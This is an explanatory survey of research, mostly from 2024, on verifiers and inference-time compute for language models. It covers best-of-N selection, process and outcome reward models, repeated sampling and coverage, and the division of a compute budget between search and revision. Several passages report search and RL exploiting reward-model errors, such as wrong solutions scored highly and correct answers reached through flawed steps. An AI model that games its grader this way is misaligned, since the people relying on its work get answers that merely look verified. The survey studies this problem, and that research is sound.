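# Verifiers and inference-time compute: the research of 2024

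## Sampling many answers and training a model to grade them

Inference-time compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after its training is finished. For years the usual way to get better answers was to train a model for longer or build a larger one. Another way is to keep the model unchanged and use more compute on each question, for instance by generating a hundred answers and keeping the best. In 2024 several research groups measured how much this improves answers, using grading methods that others had developed between 2021 and 2023.

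### Drawing answers and choosing among them

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software picks one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question gets the same answer every time. At a positive temperature it draws a token at random, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. One unusual token early on can change the rest of the solution. Each complete answer drawn this way is a sample, and the reasoning the model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought.

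Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% success rate per sample gives a pass@20 of about 88%. Pass@1 is ordinary single-sample accuracy. Coverage is the fraction of a set of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

High coverage means only that the samples often include a correct answer. Choosing that answer without an answer key is a separate problem, called selection. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and of ten samples, five give 12, three give 15 and two give 20. The problem counts towards coverage, majority voting returns 12, and best-of-10 succeeds only if the verifier gives its highest score to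 one of the three samples that answer 15.

A verifier can be a mechanical checker, such as a set of unit tests for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. It applies fixed rules and needs no training, though unit tests that cover too few cases will pass incorrect programs. Most questions have no such checker, so researchers train a second model to judge answers. They call it a reward model when it outputs a score. The trained model also makes mistakes, including false positives, where it accepts wrong solutions.

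### The first trained verifiers

Later work builds on a method from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, called GSM8K, that each take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. The GPT-3 models of the time did badly on them, and the team extrapolated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% with fine-tuning alone (further training on examples of the task).

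The researchers fine-tuned a generator for only two passes through the training problems, because longer training made its samples too similar. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on those labels to output the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each problem, and the solution the verifier scored highest became the answer. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain the researchers equated with a 30-fold increase in model size.

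The gain needed a large enough training set. Accuracy fell past 400 samples per problem because the search found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work.

Labelling by final answer marks a solution correct even if it goes wrong twice and still reaches the right number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether finer labels help. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from whether whole solutions are right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. To train their PRM, the team had annotators mark the first major mistake in model-written solutions. The steps before it counted as correct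 and the rest as incorrect. After cleaning the data, they had 1,560 labelled solutions.

With 96 samples per GSM8K problem, majority voting got 22.3% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.8% for an outcome reward model (ORM) and 14.1% for a process reward model (PRM). Training on step labels therefore lowered the final-answer error rate by only 0.7 percentage points relative to the ORM.

The team also had people check solutions with the right final answer for bad steps, which an answer key cannot catch. Such errors remained in 11.4% of these solutions when majority voting chose them, 4.4% with the ORM and 3.5% with the PRM, but raters disagreed so often that the ranges for the last two figures overlap heavily. The difference was clearer with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. When a model was rewarded only for final answers and had no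 human-written solutions to imitate, 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained bad steps, even when an ORM selected them. Using the ORM's scores as the reward cut that to 5.5%.

Oddly, the ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to GSM8K, where a correct answer is good evidence of correct steps. Their PRM also started from the ORM's parameters and was trained on few labels, which limited how much the two graders could differ.

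### *Let's Verify Step by Step*

OpenAI released *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) published the conference version a year later. The paper repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human labels and harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

Their generator was the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text. The team trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material, then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to teach it to write one step per line, which added no new skills. After that, they trained only the graders and never used them to improve the generator.

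Human labellers then read its solutions and marked each step negative, positive (correct and reasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a technically valid move that leads nowhere useful). They stopped at the first incorrect step. This kept the comparison with outcome labels fair, because the step labels then added only the location of the first error in an incorrect solution and no extra information about a correct one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Of those problems, 4,500 came from MATH's test set, so the team kept the remaining 500 test problems for evaluation.

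Labellers' time was scarce, and a grader learns little from obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed labellers mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. They estimated that this approach was 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. The estimate comes from a simulation in which a large PRM stood in for the human labellers, because the team had no budget to run the human labelling twice.

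The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, which is the estimated chance that every step is right. Suppose the problem is to solve 3(x + 2) = 21, with invented scores. One sample divides by 3 to get x + 2 = 7, subtracts 2, and answers 5. If the PRM gives its three steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94. Another sample expands the bracket wrongly to 3x + 2 = 21, gets 3x = 19, and answers 19/3. The wrong step scores 0.15, which brings the product down to about 0.14 even though the other two steps score 0.95 and 0.96. The product also penalises longer solutions, since twenty steps at 0.97 each give only 0.54. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference, solving 77.6% of the test problems against 78.2% for the product.

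The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 held-out problems. The process reward model (PRM) chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of samples, reaching 29 problems at 1,860 samples per problem.

The two graders had learned from different data, though. The ORM's training set was ten times larger and consisted of random samples, while the PRM's contained many deliberately chosen wrong answers. The ORM's labels also came from answer keys, which can mark a solution correct despite bad reasoning. To separate these effects, the team trained smaller models, with roughly 200 times less pre-training compute, on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels. One series of graders was trained on step labels from the large PRM, a second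 on whole-solution labels from the same PRM, and a third on labels from the answer key.

When each grader chose among 500 samples, the one trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Training on whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than training on labels from the answer key. So false positives in the answer-key labels explain part of the ORM's disadvantage, and not being told where the error lies explains another part. This half of the paper is the more persuasive, even though the labels came from a model and include that model's mistakes.

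Lightman and colleagues also tried the large graders on three recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams for American high-school students and on recent AMC mathematics competitions, with 100 samples per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
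| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than plain voting on all three AP exams, and its overall score is higher only because of the AMC questions. The PRM beat voting on every test. In an exam with 45 questions, each question is worth more than two percentage points, so the result for any single exam is less reliable than the pattern across them.

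### Does the reasoning itself need a grade?

The 2023 preprint *Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that process supervision, which uses labels for each step, is safer as well as more accurate. It directly rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas an outcome reward reinforces any route to the right answer, including routes that a person would reject. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost by adopting a safer method, since that loss gives developers a reason not to adopt it. Process supervision performed better than outcome supervision, which the preprint describes as a negative alignment tax. The preprint adds that it was unknown how well the result would generalize beyond mathematics.

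The evidence also falls short of the argument because the team never trained the generator against its graders, so the study could not show that a model rewarded step by step comes to reason as people would like. The figures on bad steps from Uesato and colleagues bear on that question more directly, and there, rewarding the model with an ORM's scores achieved much of the same reduction in bad steps as rewarding it step by step.

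Step labels are expensive, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether RL needs them. A learner that sees only one grade for a solution of H steps must work out which steps earned it. Jia and colleagues prove that this adds an error that grows at most polynomially with H, even though the number of possible step sequences grows exponentially. Their procedure splits the graded solutions into two halves. It uses the first half to find the step rewards whose sums best match the observed grades, fills those estimates into the second half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step-level rewards. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the added error is at most proportional to H^(3/2) × √(C/n), where n is the number of graded solutions and C measures how much more often the new policy takes a given step than the policy that produced the data.

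Learning from outcomes instead of step labels therefore increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in H, the number of steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step labels work better in practice, the likely cause is the learning algorithm and not a lack of information in the outcomes. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, learned directly from outcomes.

The theorem concerns how much data RL needs, whereas the 78.2% measures selection among finished solutions, so the theorem does not contradict that result. C can also be enormous for a language model, because the "state" at each step is all the text so far. In that case, the two kinds of supervision need comparable amounts of data, but both need a lot. Most importantly for the safety argument, the procedure recovers step rewards from the grades it receives, so if an answer key gives full marks to a solution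 that contains a mistake, nothing in the data identifies the mistake.

### Step labels without human labellers

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses step labels but produces them without human labellers. A second model, the completer, finishes a partial solution eight times. If at least one completion reaches the known answer, the last step of the partial solution gets a "hard" label of 1; otherwise it gets 0. The "soft" label is the fraction of completions that succeed, so three out of eight gives 0.375. Repeating this at every step labels the whole solution.

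Hard labels from four completions were right on 86% of the 160 steps that the team labelled by hand. Using more completions made the labels less accurate, because with enough tries the completer will sometimes recover from a bad step. Graders trained on hard labels performed about as well as those trained on soft labels.

Math-Shepherd reached 44.5% on the same 500 MATH problems when choosing among 256 samples from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K its margin over the ORM was smaller, 93.2% to 91.8%, which fits what Uesato and colleagues had found on those shorter problems. In one example from a Hungarian school exam, a sample gave the sum of six terms of a sequence as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The ORM scored this wrong solution at 0.84, higher than the 0.73 it gave a correct one, while Math-Shepherd scored the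 faulty step at 0.53 and later steps at 0.38.

Math-Shepherd's grader also beat one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a dataset that was four times larger and closer to the solutions being graded. PRM800K consists of solutions by GPT-4, which wrote differently from the models under test. Snell and colleagues encountered the same mismatch in 2024. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence that human labels are worse in themselves.

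A human labeller judges whether a step is right, whereas the completer that produces automatic labels estimates whether the solution can still succeed. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) shows that an ORM applied to an unfinished solution ends up estimating the chance of success by itself. If ten training solutions share their first two steps and six of them end correctly, the score that minimizes squared error for that shared beginning is 0.6.

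This may be the better signal for guiding a search, because a correct step may not lead to a solution. Yu and colleagues tested it on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers to make 24. Search guided by their outcome-trained model solved 78.7% of the puzzles, compared with 11.7% for majority voting over 100 samples. Jia and colleagues add that how much a step changes the chance of success is a sound reward for that step, whereas using the chance itself as the reward can mislead RL.

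Graders trained on labels made from completions are worse at finding errors than graders trained on human labels. In ProcessBench, a newer test, a grader must locate the first wrong step in a solution. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a grader trained on Math-Shepherd's completion-based labels gets an F1 score of 28.9 out of 100, while one trained on PRM800K's human labels gets 56.5.

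Their own verifier scores 85.2, close to the 87.9 of OpenAI's o1-mini, after training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. It writes an analysis, then a label for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The RL reward depends only on the verdict, but training also improves the step checking because checking steps helps the verifier reach the right verdict. When the team removed the written analysis from a related model, the gain on ProcessBench shrank from 13.9 points to 0.7. Part of the gap between 56.5 and 85.2 comes from the graders' different base models.

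Gains in finding errors have led to smaller gains in selecting answers. With eight samples per problem on five mathematics benchmarks, majority voting averages 67.8%, the new verifier 73.3% and a perfect selector 78.1%. The same base model gets 72.8% when simply prompted to act as a judge. The verifier improved less on agent tasks, where a model acts over many turns with tools. Fan and colleagues point out that these tasks often fail because the model didn't do something, which leaves no wrong step to find.

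All these graders are still trained models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards, when badly specified, are easier to exploit than outcome rewards. One response in 2026 has been to check steps mechanically. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with tests derived from the declared input and output types of each operation in a program. For questions about videos, *VideoVera* (2026) uses a rule-based generator to build a reference chain of reasoning from annotations such as object positions and action timing. A fixed procedure then compares the content and order of the model's steps with that reference. Both methods require that someone can specify in advance what a correct step looks like.

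## Drawing thousands of samples: coverage rises, selection stalls

With unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually write a correct solution to every problem. The practical questions are how fast coverage grows over a feasible number of samples and whether anyone can identify the correct ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately, drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem.

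### Coverage on five tasks

The team used 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, 130 competition problems from MiniF2F written in the formal language Lean, and the programming-contest problems of CodeContests. The fifth task was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that a model must resolve by editing a code repository. A proof checker or test suite can judge every sample on MiniF2F, CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite. GSM8K and MATH have no such checker, so the team computed their coverage from the answer key.

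All samples for a problem came from the same prompt and differed only because the temperature was positive. The model never saw its earlier attempts or the errors they produced. Given N samples, of which C were correct, the team estimated pass@k as the chance that a random subset of k includes at least one correct sample, which is 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k). With one correct sample among ten, for example, pass@5 is one half.

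On SWE-bench Lite, each sample is a whole session of browsing and editing code with software tools, so the team stopped at 250 samples per issue. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. This comparison favors repeated sampling, because an issue counts towards the 56% if any of the 250 edits passes the benchmark's tests, whereas the 43% system had to submit one edit. Programmers who already have a test for their bug can use it to pick an edit in the same way, but without one they would have to find the good edit themselves.

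Some very weak models also gained a lot. Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters, went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57%. But none of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved any CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

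Several attempts by a cheap model can also cost less than one by an expensive model. The team compared three models on SWE-bench Lite with the same tools, at 2024 prices:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Here too, the benchmark's own tests select among DeepSeek's five attempts. The team also compared two Llama 3 models by FLOPs (arithmetic operations) instead of dollars. For the same number of FLOPs, the smaller model had higher coverage on MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, but the larger one almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

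### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k samples often follows the formula c ≈ exp(ak^b), where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. With the invented values a = −3 and b = −0.3, coverage is 5% at one sample, 47% at 100 and 83% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in k then halves −log c, which measures how far coverage is from 100%. The formula fits less exactly than the laws that relate a model's error to its training compute, and it fits poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F.

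A power law is a surprising result for independent samples. On a single problem the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster than any power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, went back to the Pythia samples on 128 MATH problems and found that each problem does follow 1 − (1 − p)^k. The power law appears only in the average over problems, because many of them have a tiny p. Three problems are enough to show the effect:

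| Chance p that a sample is correct | 1 sample | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| Average coverage | 17% | 55% | 88% |

If a single sample solves a problem with probability p, the problem is unlikely to be solved with far fewer than 1/p samples and almost certain to be solved with far more. Coverage averages over problems whose 1/p varies widely, so it rises slowly. After k samples, the unsolved problems are roughly those with p below 1/k, so the shape of the coverage curve depends on how many problems have p close to zero.

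Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, −log c shrinks like k^(−β) exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(β−1). If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then β = 1 and the shortfall shrinks like 1/k. A slower law with β = 0.3 needs a density that rises steeply as p approaches zero. Three problems cannot produce a true power law, because beyond 10,000 samples only the hardest one matters and the average follows its exponential curve.

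The law therefore describes the mix of problems in a benchmark as much as it describes the model. A different mix need not produce a power law, which may be why MiniF2F fits badly. The explanation also makes it possible to forecast coverage with less compute, by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of samples and then calculating the coverage that more samples would achieve. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting the coverage curve directly. But after 10,000 failures on a problem, p could still be either one in a million or zero, and if it is zero, more sampling will not help. The Pythia models' failures on CodeContests could be of either kind.

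### Finding the correct sample

The last problems to be covered are those where perhaps one sample in several thousand is correct. On GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues tried to find these rare correct samples by majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and voting weighted by reward-model score. The reward model, ArmoRM, was an off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters that did well on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

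All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems. The best selection method improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem.

When few samples are correct, a verifier has to be very accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 samples are correct, and a verifier accepts all 10 and only 1% of the wrong ones. It still accepts about 100 wrong samples, ten for every correct one.

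Selection would be even harder if the correct answers were lucky guesses reached through invalid reasoning. To check, the team read 105 chains of thought that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the listed answer on GSM8K, and judged 96 of them valid. Even on problems where at most a tenth of the samples were correct, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. A good verifier could therefore use the reasoning to help identify correct answers, at least on these easy problems.

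Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that majority voting converges on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the most likely answer eventually wins. Suppose again that the correct answer is 15, and that a model gives it 30% of the time, 12 half the time, and 20 otherwise. Ten samples include the correct answer 97% of the time, but a vote over a thousand samples almost never selects it. Across a benchmark, voting accuracy approaches the fraction of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct.

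The correct answer wins a vote if it appears in more samples than any other answer, even without a majority. Bay and Yearick examined 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 0.88, while voting accuracy levelled off at 0.45 by about 64 samples. The correct answer had more than half the samples on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones where the wrong samples were split among different answers. In the GSM8K samples that Brown and colleagues released for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage was 1.00 and voting accuracy was 0.87.

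### Why one reward model stalled and another kept improving

This proof doesn't cover best-of-N, whose limit depends on how well the reward model ranks solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the process reward model's (PRM) lead over voting kept growing up to 1,860 samples. In one hand-picked example, the PRM found a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that the generator solved only about once in a thousand tries.

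Unlike ArmoRM, that PRM was built on GPT-4, judged individual steps, and was trained largely on convincing wrong answers from the same generator, which are the errors that a larger search turns up. One result in the paper favours the step labels. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model (ORM) got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, because the search found wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly, while the PRM held steady.

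But step labels cannot be the whole explanation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tests a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K, the same human labels. Choosing among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, it solved 83.6% of the 500 MATH problems, slightly below voting (84.2%) and far below coverage (96.0%). Another PRM of the same size, with different training, reached 87.8%, and a version ten times larger did no better. OpenAI's success therefore most likely came from training its PRM on data that matched the solutions it had to judge, though none of these experiments isolates that factor.

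Reward models may also give too little weight to the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), best-of-N results changed little when the researchers truncated the question, and fell most when they shuffled the questions. The reward models' scores seemed to depend mainly on whether the steps were consistent with one another, so a coherent solution to a misread problem could score highly.

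### Checkers that make mistakes

Test suites can be wrong too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which can pass an edit on one run and fail it on the next. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so an edit that doesn't sort its output passes only when the order happens to match what the test expects. Results were similar without the flaky problems. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset itself lists as correct. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one.

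When tests reject correct code, the system has to draw more samples. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that accepting wrong code is worse. Suppose a system draws programs until one passes the tests and then returns it. If 6% of a weak model's programs are correct and another 4% are wrong but pass, then 60% of the returned programs are correct, however many samples the system can draw. The weak model therefore can't match a stronger model that is right on 70% of its first attempts.

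To see whether real models behave this way, the team used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests to decide which programs to accept, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check which of the accepted programs were correct. On HumanEval+, they drew at least 200 samples per task from each model.

The weaker a model was on single attempts, the more of its accepted programs were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

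Stroebl and colleagues also asked when to stop sampling if returning a faulty program does harm. They tested four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the harm from a faulty program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model, even with free computation. Easy tasks get solved in the first few attempts, so programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs are wrong. When the harm was set lower, the best limit was much higher for some models than for others.

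Much of the effect comes from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so the cap is partly due to the benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Better tests would raise it. Refining programs after they had passed might raise it too, but the team didn't try this.

The cap does not apply to proof checkers, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge. If the checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so every gain in coverage on MiniF2F is also a gain in accuracy. A checker that misses some correct proofs only makes the search longer. But someone must first state the problem in a formal language, which is impractical for most questions people ask a language model.

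An answer key, by contrast, can overstate coverage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions with correct final answers for flawed reasoning. Drawing more samples did not remove the flaws. On problems from AIME, a hard American math competition, flawed solutions made up a much larger share of the successes counted by pass@N than of those chosen by best-of-N. The standard was strict, since readers also rejected solutions that skipped essential steps, but the finding still casts doubt on figures such as the 57% of MATH problems that the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was counted as solving. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, and a weak model can get many of them right by luck in 10,000 tries.

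### Combining weak verifiers

When no reliable verifier exists, one option is to combine many unreliable ones. A simple average works badly because poor verifiers count as much as good ones. Measuring which are good normally takes a lot of labelled data. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that estimates each verifier's accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree.

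Weaver first turns every score into a yes or no and drops the least useful verifiers. Let q be the share of samples that are correct. Let a₁ and a₂ be the chances that two verifiers accept a correct sample, and f₁ and f₂ the chances that they accept a wrong one. If the verifiers make their mistakes independently, both say yes with probability

a₁a₂q + f₁f₂(1 − q).

Weaver can measure this rate without knowing which samples are correct. Every pair of verifiers gives such an equation, and 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, so Weaver can search for the accuracies that best fit all the observed rates. It needs labels for about 1% of the problems to estimate q. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn the verifiers' votes on each sample into a probability that the sample is correct.

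Weaver combined scores from 33 reward models and prompted judges to choose among 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over MATH and three multiple-choice tests, it reached 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and a coverage of 91.9%. Running all the verifiers took about 35 × 10^18 FLOPs per question. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate the combined scores kept about 98% of the accuracy and cut that compute by 99.97%. On very hard sets, where few samples are correct, Weaver still had trouble finding them.

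Real verifiers often make the same mistakes, which breaks the independence assumption. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets each verifier's threshold for voting yes so that the votes look as independent as possible, using a statistic that needs no labels. FUSE roughly matched Weaver on the 70B model's samples, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU Pro it reached 91.4%, where coverage was 92.0%.

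The gap between coverage and selection accuracy stayed wide with samples from Llama 3.1 8B. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, FUSE selected a correct answer 40.5% of the time, although coverage was 95.2%. Much of that coverage probably comes from guessing, since each question has four options and random guessing would cover nearly every question in 100 tries. The stronger 70B model had lower coverage, 81.0%, presumably because it repeated its wrong answers instead of guessing.

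Lee and colleagues also tested FUSE on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, with 50 samples each from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They kept only questions with at least one correct sample, so a perfect selector would have scored 100%. A randomly chosen sample was right 52.1% of the time. Selecting with the best single verifier raised this to 53.5%, and selecting with FUSE, which combined seven verifiers, raised it to 54.3%.

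## Dividing a fixed budget between search, revision and a larger model

Repeated sampling starts every answer from scratch and uses the verifier only on finished answers. The same compute could instead go toward guiding a solution as the model writes it, correcting earlier attempts, or training a larger model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using equal amounts of compute.

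They used one Google model, PaLM 2-S*, and the 500 MATH problems that OpenAI had held out for testing its graders. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and must draw inferences from it. Prompting models to find and fix their own mistakes had mostly failed on reasoning problems, so they fine-tuned PaLM 2 separately for grading and revising.

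### Searching step by step

A search needs a process reward model (PRM) to steer an unfinished solution. The team first trained one on PRM800K but found it easy to exploit, because even best-of-N found wrong solutions that it scored highly. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset. New human labels would have been expensive, so the team generated soft labels automatically with Math-Shepherd's method, using 16 solutions per training question and 16 completions from every step.

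Snell and colleagues scored each finished solution by the PRM's score for its last step, which worked better than the product or the minimum of the step scores. This amounts to using the PRM as an outcome reward model (ORM), yet it beat an ORM trained as such on the same base model. They suggest that step labels may help mainly because the PRM learns more from them during training. They then added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

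Best-of-N applies this procedure to N complete samples. Beam search also uses the PRM along the way:

1. The model writes N candidates for the first step.
2. The PRM scores each candidate.
3. The search keeps the N/M candidates with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. The model writes M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of partial solutions back to N.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds.

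With N = 16 and M = 4, for example, the search keeps four of 16 openings and continues each in four ways.

Lookahead search is meant to make the scoring of each step more accurate. From each candidate step, the model writes up to k further steps at temperature 0, and the PRM's score at the end becomes the candidate's score. The team counted this as N × (k + 1) samples, so looking ahead three steps quadruples the compute.

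Snell and colleagues tried several beam widths and lookahead lengths, with budgets of up to 256 samples. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods with the same budget. They attribute this to over-optimisation, since a stronger search exploits more of the PRM's errors. Some of the solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

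These averages combine results that differed widely between problems. The team sorted the problems into five levels by how often PaLM 2 solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on level 5 no method made meaningful progress. On an easy problem, many samples are already correct and the PRM grades most of them properly, so more search mainly exploits the PRM's remaining errors. On a harder problem, the model seldom reaches a correct answer unaided, so the PRM's guidance helps more.

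### Revising earlier answers

The budget can also be used to show the model its earlier attempts and have it try again. To train a model to do this, Snell and colleagues drew 64 samples per question and built sequences from them, each with up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. The last wrong answer was the one closest in wording to the correct answer, so that the model would learn to repair a mistake instead of ignoring the earlier attempts.

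In one example, the model had to add f(−2), f(−1) and f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). Its first attempt got f(−2) wrong. The second got all three values right but added them incorrectly to get 5, and the third reached the correct total, 14/3. On average, accuracy rose gradually along a chain of revisions, and it kept rising in chains longer than the training sequences, which contained four earlier attempts.

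The training sequences never included a correct answer among the earlier attempts, so the model had not learned to keep one unchanged. About 38% of correct answers became wrong in the next revision. The team therefore chose among all the answers in a chain, by voting or with a verifier, instead of returning the last one. Their PRM worked less well on revised solutions than on the base model's, so they trained a separate ORM for revisions.

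For the same number of answers, revising in sequence narrowly beat sampling in parallel. Revision tends to stay near the first attempt, whereas parallel samples can take entirely different approaches. The team therefore also tried mixtures, such as several independent chains of revisions, with the verifier picking the best answer in each chain and then the best of those. With 128 answers per problem, a single chain worked best on easy problems and a mixture worked best on hard ones.

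Training the revision model with a simple form of reinforcement learning (RL) was meant to improve it, but the new model performed substantially worse the more it revised, perhaps because the training data reinforced accidental patterns.

### Choosing the method by difficulty

No method was best in every case, so Snell and colleagues defined a "compute-optimal" strategy, which uses the settings most likely to produce a correct answer for a given question and budget. Finding those settings for a single question would require knowing its answer, so the team chose them by question difficulty instead. They drew 2,048 samples per question, divided the questions into five equal groups by pass@1, and chose the best method for each group. They made the choice on half of each group and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves.

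In the search experiments, this strategy nearly matched best-of-N while using 16 samples instead of 64. With revisions, it beat best-of-N while using 64 samples instead of 256.

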